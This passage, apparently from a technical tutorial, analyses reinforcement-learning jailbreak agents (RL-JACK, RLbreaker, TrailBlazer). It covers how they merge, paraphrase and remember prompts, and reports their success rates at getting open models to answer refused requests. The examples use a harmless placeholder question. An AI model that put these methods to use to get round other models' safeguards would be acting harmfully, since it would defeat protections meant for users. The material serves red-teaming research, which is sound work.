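provided that $\gamma K_T$ is below 1. The formula adds up the effects of a small difference between two prompts. The difference changes the immediate reward by up to $K_R$ per unit of distance. It then grows or shrinks by a factor of up to $K_T$ at each transition, while the discount factor reduces its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K_R = 1$, a transition constant of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.8, and a constant of 1 gives a bound of 10. Above about 1.11 there is no bound for endless episodes. An episode of five steps has only five terms to add, so even a transition constant of 2 gives a finite bound, but it is about 22, which says little about nearby prompts.

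The theorem doesn't involve step size. Under full rewriting, $K_T$ is 0. The reward for an action doesn't depend on the current prompt either, so $K_R$ is also 0. The formula then gives the earlier result that every prompt for the same request has the same value.

*On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) examines how far from a state its best action remains the best. If that action's value exceeds the next best by $\Delta$, moving a distance $x$ can lower the best action's value by at most $K_Q x$ and raise the other's by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays ahead as long as $x$ is less than $\Delta / (2K_Q)$. For example, if lengthening the ball question is worth 0.6, rewording it is worth 0.3 and $K_Q$ is 3, lengthening remains the better choice for any prompt less than 0.05 away. After a step shorter than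 that, the agent can safely reuse what it knew about which action is better.

This advantage does not require consecutive prompts to be close. The agent only needs each new prompt to be close to some prompt from its training, possibly from another episode. Full rewrites may meet this condition well, because seven new-setting actions produce seven families of prompts, and training visits each family repeatedly. A long chain of small edits, however, could drift into wording that no training episode reached.

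Le Lan and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that varies continuously with the state must choose the same action everywhere if the state space is connected (all in one piece) and the actions are discrete. An agent that uses more than one action therefore needs either boundaries where its choice changes abruptly or, as in RL-JACK, action probabilities that change gradually with the state.

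### Close by which measure?

All of these results depend on how one measures the distance between states. Le Lan and colleagues show this with two extreme cases. If every pair of different states is at distance 1, every bounded function is Lipschitz, so any reward or value function counts as continuous. But no state has neighbours from which the agent could generalise, and changing a comma is as large a step as replacing the whole prompt. If all states are at distance 0, every step has size zero and only constant functions are continuous.

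A useful distance lies between these extremes and reflects what matters for the agent's decisions. Asadi and colleagues tested this on small random problems with ten states. When each state's reward was its position in the list, a measure of model error that included distance was a good guide to errors in predicted value. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage over measures that ignored distance. Le Lan and colleagues estimated the values of unfamiliar states in their random MDPs by copying the value of the nearest known state. These estimates were poor when the distance isolated most states from one another and better when values varied continuously under it.

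One distance they study, the bisimulation metric, comes directly from the rewards and transitions:

$$d(x, y) = \max_a \left(|R(x, a) - R(y, a)| + \gamma W_d(x, y, a)\right)$$

Here $W_d(x, y, a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states from $x$ and $y$ under action $a$. Two states are close if every action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to similar next states.

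When the agent rewrites the whole prompt, each action's average reward and next prompt don't depend on the current prompt, so this metric puts all prompts for one request at distance 0. The shopkeeper prompt and the museum prompt may share hardly a word, but the jump between them in text and embedding is irrelevant to the agent's decision because it doesn't change the results of any later action. Le Lan and colleagues note that the bisimulation metric is hard to compute and estimate, so designers generally have to rely on a text encoder, whose similarity scores may not match the target model's behaviour.

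### Assigning credit for a result

Small steps also make it easier to see which change in the text produced a result. In the ball episode, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.92 when the helper model lengthened the prompt. If the model changed only a few words, those words are the obvious explanation, provided that the reward doesn't vary much for unrelated reasons. After a full rewrite, the increase could have come from the setting, the wording or the length.

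RL-JACK's agent benefits from this less than a human reader would, because it never chooses individual words. It learns only whether a kind of change tends to earn a high reward from a given prompt. A full rewrite is easy to judge because its reward depends on a single action. When edits accumulate, the reward at the fifth step depends on all five actions, and the agent needs many episodes to work out how much each one contributed.

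## How do crossover and paraphrase keep consecutive prompts close?

RL-JACK adds a step so that changing the setting doesn't erase the current prompt. The helper model still writes the new setting from the test request, but it then merges that text with the current prompt to form the next state. This step is called **crossover**, after the operation in genetic algorithms that combines two parents into an offspring with parts of both.

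### RL-JACK's transition rule

The helper model's behaviour depends on the agent's current and previous actions. Suppose the current prompt is "A shopkeeper is labelling toys. What colour is the ball?"

| The agent picks | The helper model | Possible next prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A new-setting action that differs from its last action | Writes a new setting from the test request, then merges it with the current prompt | "A museum shopkeeper is labelling a toy exhibit. What colour is the ball?" |
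| The same action as last time | Paraphrases the current prompt | "A shopkeeper is writing labels for toys. Which colour does the ball have?" |
| One of the three other actions, if it differs from the last action | Changes the current prompt directly | "A shopkeeper is labelling toys and has one label left. What colour is the ball?" |

At the first step, the current prompt is the bare request. Any new setting already contains that request, so merging the two should change little.

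Chen and colleagues don't explain why a repeated action leads to a paraphrase, but their training set-up suggests a possible reason. The helper model's output is repeatable during training, so picking the museum action twice would produce the same museum text twice. Merging that text in again would only push the prompt further towards it, while a paraphrase at least gives the target model new wording.

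Taken literally, the rule for repeated actions also covers the three direct changes. If one of these changes lengthens the prompt, an agent that chooses it twice in a row gets a paraphrase the second time instead of lengthening the prompt again.

### Merging as averaging

A simple model shows what merging does to the search. Treat the current prompt as a vector $s$ and the new text as a vector $n$, and suppose that the merge takes a weighted average:

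$$s' = (1-\alpha)s + \alpha n$$

Here $\alpha$ is the new text's share, between 0 and 1. Subtracting $s$ from both sides gives $s' - s = \alpha(n - s)$, so the step size is $\alpha$ times the distance to the new text.

Let the shop prompt be (8, 0) and the museum prompt (0, 6), which are 10 apart.

| $\alpha$ | Next state | Step size | Cosine similarity to the shop prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full rewrite) | (0, 6) | 10 | 0 |
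| ½ | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.80 |
| ¼ | (6, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.97 |

Each merge reduces the share of older text in the prompt. After $k$ merges, the starting state makes up $(1-\alpha)^k$ of the prompt, which for $\alpha = 1/2$ and five merges is 1/32, or about 3%. In a five-step RL-JACK episode, the first setting the helper model writes can go through at most four more merges. After four merges at the same $\alpha$, it makes up 1/16 of the final prompt, or about 6%. For it to make up half, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.16, and each new setting would then have little effect when merged in.

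Merging also brings different starting points together. If the agent takes the same new-setting action from two prompts for the same request, the same $n$ enters both averages and cancels out of the difference:

$$s'_1 - s'_2 = (1-\alpha)(s_1 - s_2)$$

With $\alpha = ½$, the two prompts end each step half as far apart as they started. The transition's Lipschitz constant is $1-\alpha$, compared with 0 for a full rewrite. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore shortens the step but makes the next prompt depend more on the current one. Suppose the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between the new prompts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound from Asadi and colleagues then implies that an action's value can vary by at most about 0.9 per unit of distance between current prompts when $\alpha$ is ½, and about 2.3 when it is ¼.

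Merging shortens the steps most when an agent goes back and forth between settings. If the agent alternates between the shop and the museum, every step has size 10 under full rewriting. Merging with $\alpha = ½$ shrinks the steps to about 3.3 once the prompts settle into a cycle in which each is two-thirds one setting and one-third the other.

The account above is a simplified model. When a language model merges two texts, there is no fixed $\alpha$, and the embedding of the merged text need not be the average of the two original embeddings. The helper model might keep both texts nearly whole, drop one, or write something that resembles neither.

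The easiest case to analyse is the one where the helper model keeps everything. If all the texts have the same length and the model joins them, the second text makes up half of the prompt when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and the fifth makes up a fifth. In effect, $\alpha$ falls at each merge and old texts don't fade relative to new ones, so each of the five texts makes up a fifth of the final prompt. However, the prompt grows with every merge. Old material fades when the helper model keeps the prompt at a constant length, because it then has to discard text.

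### When the offspring lies between its parents

Researchers in evolutionary computation have a stricter definition of a merge that stays close. Moraglio and Poli (2004), in *Topological Interpretation of Crossover*, required every offspring $c$ of parents $a$ and $b$ to satisfy

$$d(a, c) + d(c, b) = d(a, b)$$

where $d$ is a distance on the search space. The offspring lies on a shortest route from one parent to the other, so going through it adds no detour. Later papers call an operator with this property a **geometric crossover**. The averaging model satisfies the definition under ordinary straight-line distance, since $c$ is $\alpha d(a, b)$ from one parent and $(1-\alpha) d(a, b)$ from the other.

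If $a$ is the current prompt, the equation guarantees that the step to $c$ is no longer than a full jump to $b$. It doesn't guarantee a shorter step, because an exact copy of $b$ also satisfies it. We expect a shorter step because crossover takes some material from each parent. If the parents are equally long strings and crossover chooses between them with equal probability wherever they differ, the average step is half the full jump.

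For texts of different lengths, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *A Mathematical Unification of Geometric Crossovers Defined on Phenotype Space*, describe a procedure that satisfies the equation under edit distance. It stretches the two sequences with gaps until they match as well as possible, and then takes each position from one parent or the other. With whole words as the units, two ball questions line up like this:

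| Parent | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | What | colour | is | the | – | ball | on | the | shelf |
| B | What | colour | is | the | small | ball | – | – | – |

Parent A, "What colour is the ball on the shelf?", and parent B, "What colour is the small ball?", are four single-word edits apart. Taking "small" from B and the rest from A gives "What colour is the small ball on the shelf?", which is one edit from A and three from B. Leaving out both "small" and "on the shelf" gives "What colour is the ball?", which is three edits from A and one from B. In both cases, the child's distances from A and B add up to four, the distance between the parents.

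A helper model merging the same questions might return "Could you tell me the colour of the small ball on the shelf?" This reads well and contains all the information in both parents. But it is seven word edits from A and nine from B, for a total of 16. By this measure, A is closer to B than to the merged question.

Paraphrase corresponds to what Moraglio and Poli call an ε-mutation, an operator whose every possible output lies within a distance ε of the original. Rewording "What colour is the ball?" as "Which colour does the ball have?" takes three word edits in a five-word question but barely changes its meaning, so a paraphrase is a small step mainly under a distance that measures meaning. Even then, ε must be large enough to cover the worst output, so one bad paraphrase in a thousand makes the guarantee nearly useless.

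### Why a helper model guarantees none of this

Moraglio and Poli, in *Inbreeding Properties of Geometric Crossover and Non-geometric Recombinations*, give a test which shows that, for many operators, no distance puts every merge between its parents. If both parents are the same text $a$, the equation becomes $2d(a, c) = 0$, so the only permitted offspring is $a$ itself. A helper model that merges "What colour is the ball?" with itself and returns "Which colour does the ball have?" fails the test under every possible distance.

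One option is to treat all paraphrases of a text as a single state. Yoon and colleagues develop the mathematics for problems in which many representations stand for one object, and they define the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members. Rewording a text within its group then doesn't count as movement. However, grouping requires that if text 1 means the same as text 2, and text 2 the same as text 3, then text 1 means the same as text 3. This doesn't hold over a long chain of texts that are only nearly synonymous. Grouping would also hide differences that matter in red-teaming, because a target model may refuse one wording and answer another.

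In experiments, the texts that language models produce by crossover tend to stay near their parents, though this is not guaranteed. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) listed several parent texts one after another, let a language model continue the list, and treated whatever it added as offspring. The model had been trained only to predict what comes next in a text, and they did not instruct it to combine the parents.

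The first experiment used strings of six zeros and ones and a model with 800 million parameters. With three parents, the model reliably produced valid new strings. It produced the most new strings with four parents, and with five it more often copied a parent exactly. To test whether offspring resemble their parents, one group of parents was chosen to be one change away from all ones, and another to be one change away from all zeros. Offspring of the parents near all ones were significantly closer to all ones, and offspring of the parents near all zeros were significantly closer to all zeros.

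But an offspring that continues the parents' pattern may not lie between them. For example, 011111 and 101111 differ in two places, so any offspring between them has to keep the four ones they share. The string 111110 continues the pattern, since it also has a single zero, but it is two changes from each parent. Those distances add up to four, while the parents are only two changes apart. A good pattern-completer could easily produce this string.

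Meyerson and colleagues also used the method to evolve ten-digit strings towards all ones. The method reached the goal in 16 of 20 runs and conventional crossover with occasional random changes reached it in all 20, but average scores were higher with the language model. In a separate test, larger models produced more valid strings and more new ones, so a current helper model would probably do better. Unlike Meyerson's method, RL-JACK merges only two texts and explicitly asks the helper model to combine them. That request should help the offspring keep material from both parents, but it doesn't limit how much the helper model rewrites or adds.

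### Keeping the request out of the merge

RL-JACK merges complete prompts, so a merge can change the test request along with its setting. Suppose the helper model combines the shop and museum prompts into "A museum shopkeeper is labelling a toy exhibit. How should the label describe the ball?" This is a reasonable blend, but the question is no longer about colour. If the target model replies that the ball is made of rubber, the reply provides no evidence about the rule being tested.

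RLbreaker avoids this problem by keeping the request separate from the text around it. Chen and colleagues write the complete prompt as

$$p = E(m, q)$$

where $q$ is the request, $m$ is the surrounding text, or wrapper, and $E$ inserts the request into the wrapper. An edit turns $m$ into $m'$, and the next prompt is $E(m', q)$. The helper model can still delete the placeholder that marks where the request belongs, but a program can detect that with a simple text search and ask for another version. Detecting that a reworded question has changed its meaning is much harder.

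The benefit grows with the number of edits. If each rewrite of a complete prompt had a 95% chance of preserving the request, the request would survive five rewrites 77% of the time. RL-JACK's new settings reduce this risk somewhat because the helper model writes each one from the original request, which reintroduces the question. In a series of paraphrases, each is written from the previous one, so a lost request is not restored.

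Separating the wrapper from the request also makes the wrapper reusable. RLbreaker keeps the wrappers it produced during training and inserts new requests into them at test time. An RL-JACK prompt is harder to reuse because the request may be part of the story.

However, a wrapper that doesn't mention the request can fit it badly. For example, "A museum guide is describing a painting" is an odd introduction to a question about a ball, and an agent that is allowed to edit only the wrapper can't change the question to fit.

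Crossover has a smaller role in RLbreaker, where it is one of five actions the agent can choose, alongside rewording, shortening, lengthening and writing a similar wrapper with different content. No rule applies crossover to the results of the other actions, so writing a similar wrapper can replace most of the current one in a single step. RL-JACK is designed to make every change of setting gradual, while RLbreaker's agent can learn when a merge is worthwhile if the rewards are informative enough.

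### Smaller edits in ordinary prompt optimisation

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve prompts for ordinary tasks, and some of those systems change the prompt much less at each step. *TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to edit prompts for text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The agent starts from a human-written instruction, which a program splits into phrases. It can swap two phrases, delete one, add one, exchange the worked examples in the prompt, or change the words used as labels.

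A program carries out these edits exactly, with no helper model involved. Each transition is deterministic, and everything outside the edited part stays as it was. The drawback is a long list of actions. An instruction with $l$ phrases allows

$$\frac{l(l-1)}{2} + 2l$$

edits, which is 14 for four phrases and 65 for ten. RL-JACK, which leaves the wording to its helper model, needs only ten.

Zhang and colleagues also chose a reward that suits gradual editing. If $f(p)$ is the score of a prompt, the reward for an edit is the improvement it brings:

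$$r_t = f(p_t) - f(p_{t-1})$$

Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum of rewards, leaving the final score minus the initial one. This would remove RL-JACK's incentive to collect refusals instead of succeeding. Suppose the bare ball question also scores 0.60. The three-step ball episode, with scores of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.92, would then earn rewards of 0, 0.04 and 0.28, while five refusals at 0.60 would earn 0 in total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the successful episode's rewards would still add up to about 0.26.

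Small edits are easy to undo. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent could get stuck changing prompt A into B and B back into A, because it had no record of how it had reached either. They gave the policy its action history to break the loop. RL-JACK's paraphrases could also loop. During training, the helper model always paraphrases a given text the same way, so if it ever returns to earlier wording, an agent that keeps repeating its action will cycle through the same prompts until the episode ends. An action history would help here too, and it would also let the agent predict when its next choice will trigger a paraphrase.

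TEMPERA outscored earlier methods by 1.8% on one sentiment benchmark and 3.9% on another. Those gains don't isolate the effect of small edits, since TEMPERA also tailors its prompt to each input. It also starts from a human-written instruction that usually works fairly well, whereas a red-teaming agent starts from a bare test request that the target model normally refuses.

### What merging costs

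Small changes in meaning can add up over several paraphrases. If each paraphrase stays within ε of the previous text, the fifth can be as far as 5ε from the original. For example, "What colour is the ball?" might become "What shade is the ball?" and then "How dark is the ball?" Each question is close to the one before, but "quite dark" answers the last one without naming a colour. Comparing each new prompt with the original request, instead of with the previous prompt, would detect this drift.

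Merging settings that don't belong together can produce a confusing prompt, which a target model may fail to answer because it can't follow the question. Even a prompt that makes sense can become too long. *An Efficient Genetic Programming System with Geometric Semantic Operators* (2012) describes a crossover for computer programs that places offspring exactly between their parents in behaviour but makes them about twice as large. After five generations of doubling, a program would be 32 times as large. RL-JACK's prompts would grow more slowly because each merge adds one newly written text, but if every text had 100 words and the helper model kept them all, the prompt would reach 500 words by the fifth step. Long mixtures are also less useful to developers, who have to work out which part of the prompt caused the failure before they know what to repair.

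A merge needs two helper calls, one to write the new setting and another to combine it with the current prompt. An untrained agent that picks among ten actions at random would need a merge on 63% of steps after the first, since seven of the ten actions create a setting and the action differs from the previous one nine times in ten. It would therefore average 1.63 helper calls per step instead of one. The RL-JACK paper caps queries to the target model, but that cap doesn't count the extra helper calls. RL-JACK's total running time against Llama2-7b-chat was 860 minutes, compared with 867 for the genetic system GPTFuzzer, which suggests that the extra calls were manageable.

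Merging can be slow to move the search away from a poor prompt. Suppose the target model refuses whenever more than a tenth of the prompt comes from the shop setting. A full rewrite removes the shop in one step. Merging takes four steps to bring its share below a tenth with $\alpha = ½$, and nine with $\alpha = ¼$, which is longer than an RL-JACK episode. Averaging also confines the search to mixtures of the texts it has already used. If the museum and classroom settings are no better than the shop, no blend in the averaging model can reach a new setting, and the agent has to rely on its three direct changes.

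RLbreaker gets around this at test time by restarting from a different wrapper, but RL-JACK's agent has no action that discards the current prompt. Adding one could let the agent merge while the prompt was improving and deliberately jump to a different one when it was not. The agent would then have to learn from its rewards when to give up on a prompt, and five steps leave little time for that.

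## How does the size of the state space limit the design?

The RL-JACK paper bases its design on the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, there are $60{,}000^{10}$ possible ten-token prompts, or about $6 \times 10^{47}$. Chen and colleagues use this number to argue against an agent that builds prompts token by token. Most of these prompts are nonsense, and a pre-trained language model already gives nonsense a low probability. An agent without pre-training would have to learn this from rewards, and the paper's cap of 10,000 queries is too low to try every token even once.

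### Many small steps or a few large ones

Adding one token is the smallest change an agent can make to a prompt, but changing the meaning takes many such steps. Suppose the agent is adding "A shopkeeper is labelling toys" after the ball question. Halfway through, the prompt reads "What colour is the ball? A shopkeeper is", and the target model's reply to this fragment is little guide to how it would respond to the finished sentence. An agent limited to five steps could not finish the sentence.

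An agent that chooses among ten kinds of change has only $10^5$ possible sequences of choices in a five-step episode. It has fewer choices to learn about, and each one changes the prompt much more. The set of possible prompts is still as large, because the helper model can write any text.

In both 2024 papers, an agent that added one token at a time had a success rate of zero. In the RL-JACK comparison, its replies were about as similar to the reference answers (0.506 and 0.504 on two target models) as those of an agent that chose among the ten actions at random (0.501 and 0.500). The token agent also had thousands of times as many actions and could only add text at the end, so these results don't isolate the effect of step size.

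### Merging multiplies the reachable prompts

Merging the new setting with the current prompt shortens the step, but it also lets the agent reach many more prompts. For example, RL-JACK has seven new-setting actions, and in training the helper model always returns the same text for the same input. With full rewriting, each of these actions therefore leads to one fixed prompt per request, while merging lets the result also depend on every earlier action.

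| Step | Possible prompts with full rewriting | Possible prompts with merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | The same 7 | 49 |
| 3 | The same 7 | 343 |
| 4 | The same 7 | 2,401 |
| 5 | The same 7 | 16,807 |
| Different prompts in total | 7 | 19,607 |

These are upper limits, because two paths may produce the same text. The three actions that edit the current prompt raise both totals. If we ignore the special rule for repeated actions, all ten actions can reach at most 1,210 prompts without merging and 111,110 with it.

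The episode ends after the fifth step, so the agent chooses an action only at the bare request and at the 2,800 prompts from the first four steps. That is still far more than it can visit, because 10,000 queries across 208 training requests allow at most about 48 prompts per request on average. Forty-eight prompts would be enough to try each of the seven fully rewritten prompts almost seven times, but they cover only 0.25% of the 19,607 merged ones.

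The agent therefore has to treat similar prompts alike, and how well this works depends on how much each merge changes the prompt. In the averaging model, where $\alpha$ is the new text's share, putting two prompts through the same merge multiplies the distance between them by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = ½$, two shared merges reduce the distance to a quarter, so an agent that ignores differences of that size needs to know only the last two settings, which have 49 possible combinations. With $\alpha = ¼$, each merge keeps more of the earlier text, so the same reduction takes five shared merges and the agent has to distinguish 16,807 combinations.

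### What a fixed encoder can lose

In RLbreaker, Chen and colleagues wanted the state to contain the key information without having too many dimensions, so they used a fixed text encoder, which turns every prompt into a list of numbers of the same length. A small network can then process a long prompt as easily as a short one, but it can only use distinctions that the encoder preserves.

A sentence encoder is unlikely to give two different prompts exactly the same list of numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a test that put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence. The models predicted the same next word each time, but no two prompts had the same internal representation. The test used language models rather than sentence encoders, but the result suggests that exact collisions are not the main concern.

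A more realistic problem is that prompts with different meanings can have nearly identical embeddings. "Name the colour of the ball" and "Do not name the colour of the ball" differ by two words and ask for opposite things. Embedding models handle such pairs poorly. In tests with sentences altered to change their meaning, *Sentence Smith* (2025) reports that negation caused errors in 29.17% of cases, compared with about 9% when a more general word replaced a specific one. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), an older model, FastText, placed negated sentences closer to the original than lightly garbled copies were. Some other models separated the two groups well, but longer sentences made the separation harder, and red-teaming prompts are often much longer than a sentence.

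*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder on synthetic examples and significantly improved its handling of negation, with comparable performance on general benchmarks. RL-JACK's encoder is frozen, so it can't improve in this way, however many rewards the agent collects.

It is unclear how much this matters for red-teaming. RLbreaker's success rate changed little when Chen and colleagues replaced its encoder with a smaller one. Both encoders may preserve what the agent needs, or the agent may make little use of the prompt. Training an agent that receives the same vector for every prompt would distinguish these explanations.

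### Is leaving out the reply worth the saving?

Leaving the target model's reply out of the state saves less computation than the two 2024 papers suggest. However long the reply is, its embedding has a fixed length. Adding a second embedding of 1,024 numbers to RL-JACK's input would add about a million parameters to the 2.1 million in its classifier. During training, RL-JACK already computes the reply's embedding for the reward. At test time, it would need one extra encoder pass per reply, which takes much less computation than generating the reply.

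The RLbreaker paper also argues that the reward captures the quality of the reply. That helps in training, where the reward changes the policy. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, so it can't use a promising reply to choose its next action within the same episode. A better argument for leaving the reply out of the state is that extra inputs can take more data to learn from, and these agents have very little.

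### When is the current prompt enough?

The current prompt is a **sufficient state** if nothing else about the past would change the agent's best choice. This can hold even when the target model's replies are random. Suppose the model names the ball's colour 30% of the time when it receives a certain prompt, and each reply is independent of the others. An agent that already knows that rate learns nothing from another refusal.

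In practice, the agent doesn't know how often a prompt works. Suppose instead that a prompt is equally likely to be one that works half the time or one that never works. After one refusal, the chance that it never works is two-thirds, and after three it is eight-ninths. The agent now has more reason to try something else, but the prompt is the same as it was before the first attempt.

This is a **partially observable Markov decision process**, in which the agent can't see everything that affects the outcome, so the best choice depends on what the whole history suggests about the hidden part. Even if the target model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, seeing the reply can be useful, because the agent would have to reproduce the target model to work it out from the prompt.

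RL-JACK's state leaves out the previous action and the number of steps left. Including both would take only eleven more numbers, ten for the action and one for the steps.

A conversation needs a much larger state, because the target model reads the earlier messages too. "What about its colour?" makes sense only if someone has already mentioned the ball. In the formal model by Belaire and colleagues, the target model determines the next state by writing its reply one token at a time. A reply $v$ of $n$ tokens has the probability

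$$P(v \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\mu(v_i \mid s, a, v_{<i})$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the agent's new message, and $v_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $v_i$. Each factor is the probability that the target model $\mu$ produces that token next. The conversation has no fixed maximum length, so neither does the state. Belaire and colleagues argue that withholding the history from the target model can inflate success rates, because the model loses context that it could use to defend itself.

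In the persuasion tests in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), the attacker remembers earlier attempts, but the target model starts afresh each time and sees only the current prompt. Each attempt's chance of success therefore depends only on that prompt. The attacker's memory can still help it choose a better next prompt, because earlier replies show how the target model behaves.

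A full transcript isn't always the best way to store this information. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, built a conversational red-teaming system in which a language model maintains a short summary of past attempts. They acknowledge that the target model's disposition is hidden and that treating the summary as a complete state is an approximation. They did not train the system with reinforcement learning, but they did compare different kinds of memory:

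| What the attacker remembers | Tasks with a success in five runs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary, including failed turns | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| The conversation, plus the reason each failed turn failed | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| The conversation without its failed turns | 36.1% | 7,570 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping a memory of past failures, and the summary added less than three percentage points. The comparison used only two target models, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, both now old. In some failed runs, the conversation drifted and the summary began to list the new topic as the goal, so a short state can lose the original request, as a chain of paraphrases can.

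### TrailBlazer puts the history back

Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TrailBlazer*, tested a larger state in a system based on RLbreaker. They kept RLbreaker's five actions and its reward, but gave the agent a record of up to $K$ earlier steps:

$$\hat{s}_t = [\phi(p_t), h_{t-1}, \dots, h_{t-K}], \qquad h_i = (\phi(p_i), y_i, r_i, a_i)$$

Here $\phi(p_t)$ is the embedding of the current prompt. Each record $h_i$ contains the embedding of an earlier prompt, four features of the target model's reply ($y_i$), the reward ($r_i$) and the action ($a_i$). An embedding has 1,024 numbers and a record has 1,030, so a state with five records has 6,174 numbers.

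The four reply features are crude. The first is 1 if the reply contains refusal keywords, and the second is the share of five toxic keywords that appear in it. The other two measure length. One is the number of characters, up to a limit, and the other is a capped count of tokens, although it is called "perplexity", which normally means how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The reward may be more informative because it compares the whole reply with a reference answer. If the program calculates the reward the same way at test time, it needs a reference answer for every test request, whereas RLbreaker does not.

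The full version of TrailBlazer uses attention to compress the records into one. It compares each record with the current prompt and gives it a weight:

$$w = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_Q\,\phi(p_t))(W_K H)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = w\,W_V H$$

$H$ contains the $K$ records, $d$ is the length of one record, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If three earlier steps get weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first contributes most to the combined record $\tilde{h}$. The agent then takes as input the current prompt's embedding and this one record, about 2,050 numbers, however many steps it stores.

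### How much did the history help?

Yoon and colleagues trained on 364 requests from AdvBench, the public set of 520 that the 2024 papers also used, and tested on the other 156. Each method had up to 50 queries per test request, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The targets were four open models with 11 to 20 billion parameters. Account restrictions stopped the researchers from training against commercial models.

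Their query figures include only successful requests, which favours a method that fails on difficult ones. The last column below adds the failures, assuming each used all 50 queries.

| Target model | Method | Success rate | Queries per success, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | RLbreaker | 37.18% | 21.38 | 106 |
| | TrailBlazer | 95.51% | 6.31 | 8.7 |
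| Gemma 3-12B | RLbreaker | 98.71% | 1.58 | 2.2 |
| | TrailBlazer | 100.00% | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | RLbreaker | 89.74% | 6.80 | 12.5 |
| | TrailBlazer | 96.79% | 5.65 | 7.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | RLbreaker | 4.48% | 26.00 | 1,092 |
| | TrailBlazer | 85.30% | 21.77 | 30 |

TrailBlazer had a large advantage on the two models where RLbreaker did poorly. On Gemma, where RLbreaker rarely failed, TrailBlazer needed more queries. This fits the idea that a record of failures is useful only when there are failures to learn from. The same pattern appeared on HarmBench, another collection of requests, without further training. TrailBlazer's success rate was 54.09% on GPT-oss, compared with RLbreaker's 5.03%, and 98.11% on Gemma, compared with 94.96%.

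The size of TrailBlazer's advantage depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the GPT-oss replies, TrailBlazer's success rate fell from 85.30% to 21.79%, and RLbreaker's fell from 4.48% to 1.28%. TrailBlazer remained ahead with all three judges on all three target models in this comparison.

To separate the effect of history from that of attention, Yoon and colleagues also tested an agent that read five records without weighting them. Its success rate was 60.25% on Llama and 74.84% on GPT-oss, between RLbreaker and the full system on both models. They also varied the number of records in the full system, with Llama as the target:

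| Steps remembered | Success rate | Queries per success, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLbreaker) | 37.18% | 21.4 |
| 1 | 65.38% | 17.9 |
| 2 | 85.26% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 83.33% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 89.74% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 95.51% | 6.3 |

With only one record, the attention weight is always 1, so the increase from 37.18% to 65.38% can't come from choosing among past steps. Longer histories generally helped, but not steadily. The drop between two and three steps was only three test requests.

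The improvement from four to five records is harder to explain. A training episode has at most five steps, so when the agent chooses its last action, it has only four earlier steps to remember. If the history is empty at the start of each episode, the fifth slot is never used in training. The drop in queries from 17.9 to 6.3 could then reflect chance differences between training runs. Repeated runs would show how much these results vary.

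### Does a small state still make sense?

The main argument for small states in 2024 was that they need less compute, and TrailBlazer weakens it. Its training took between 18,266 and 24,416 seconds, depending on the number of records, compared with 23,958 seconds for RLbreaker. Memory use stayed between 4,500 and 4,800 MB. Querying language models probably takes most of the time, so a few thousand more inputs to a small network make little difference.

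The results still give some support to compression. On Llama, five unweighted records gave a lower success rate (60.25%) than a single record in the full system (65.38%). The difference is only eight requests, but it suggests that giving the agent more numbers is not enough to raise the success rate.

History may also account for less of the improvement over RLbreaker than it seems. An RLbreaker agent trained on Qwen succeeded on 53.20% of requests when tested on Llama, compared with 37.18% for the one trained on Llama. An agent without memory can do better on Llama than the main comparison suggests. TrailBlazer also trains with a value network, which the published RLbreaker method omits, so the state may not be the only difference between the two systems.

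The experiments also don't show which part of the record matters. Yoon and colleagues suggest that agents without memory get stuck in loops of refusals on GPT-oss. If so, the previous action and the refusal flag might provide most of the benefit, and the agent wouldn't need thousands of extra inputs. They did not test a record that small.

Memory also did not let the agent adapt to every new target. A TrailBlazer agent trained on Llama succeeded on only 1.28% of requests against GPT-oss, the same rate as RLbreaker, while one trained on GPT-oss succeeded on 93.59% against Llama. A record of past replies helps only if the agent has learned what those replies imply, and the agent trained on Llama apparently learned little that applied to GPT-oss.

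Including past steps in the state multiplies the number of possible states, much as merging does. With seven full-rewrite actions, there are only seven possible prompts but 19,607 possible sequences of up to five actions. Merging stores some of that history in the prompt, where it also affects the target model. TrailBlazer stores the history separately from the prompt, so its agent could discard a whole setting and still have a record that it failed, but it would lose any wording in the discarded prompt that had worked.

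## Does a small change in the prompt produce a small change in the reward?

A small change in the prompt can produce a large change in the reward, because a target model may refuse one wording and answer another that is almost the same. In the first ball episode, the target model declined to answer "Which colour does the ball have?" but answered "Which colour does the ball on the table have?" The three extra words raised the reward from 0 to 1. Merging and paraphrasing keep consecutive prompts close, but this helps the agent only if nearby prompts also earn similar rewards.

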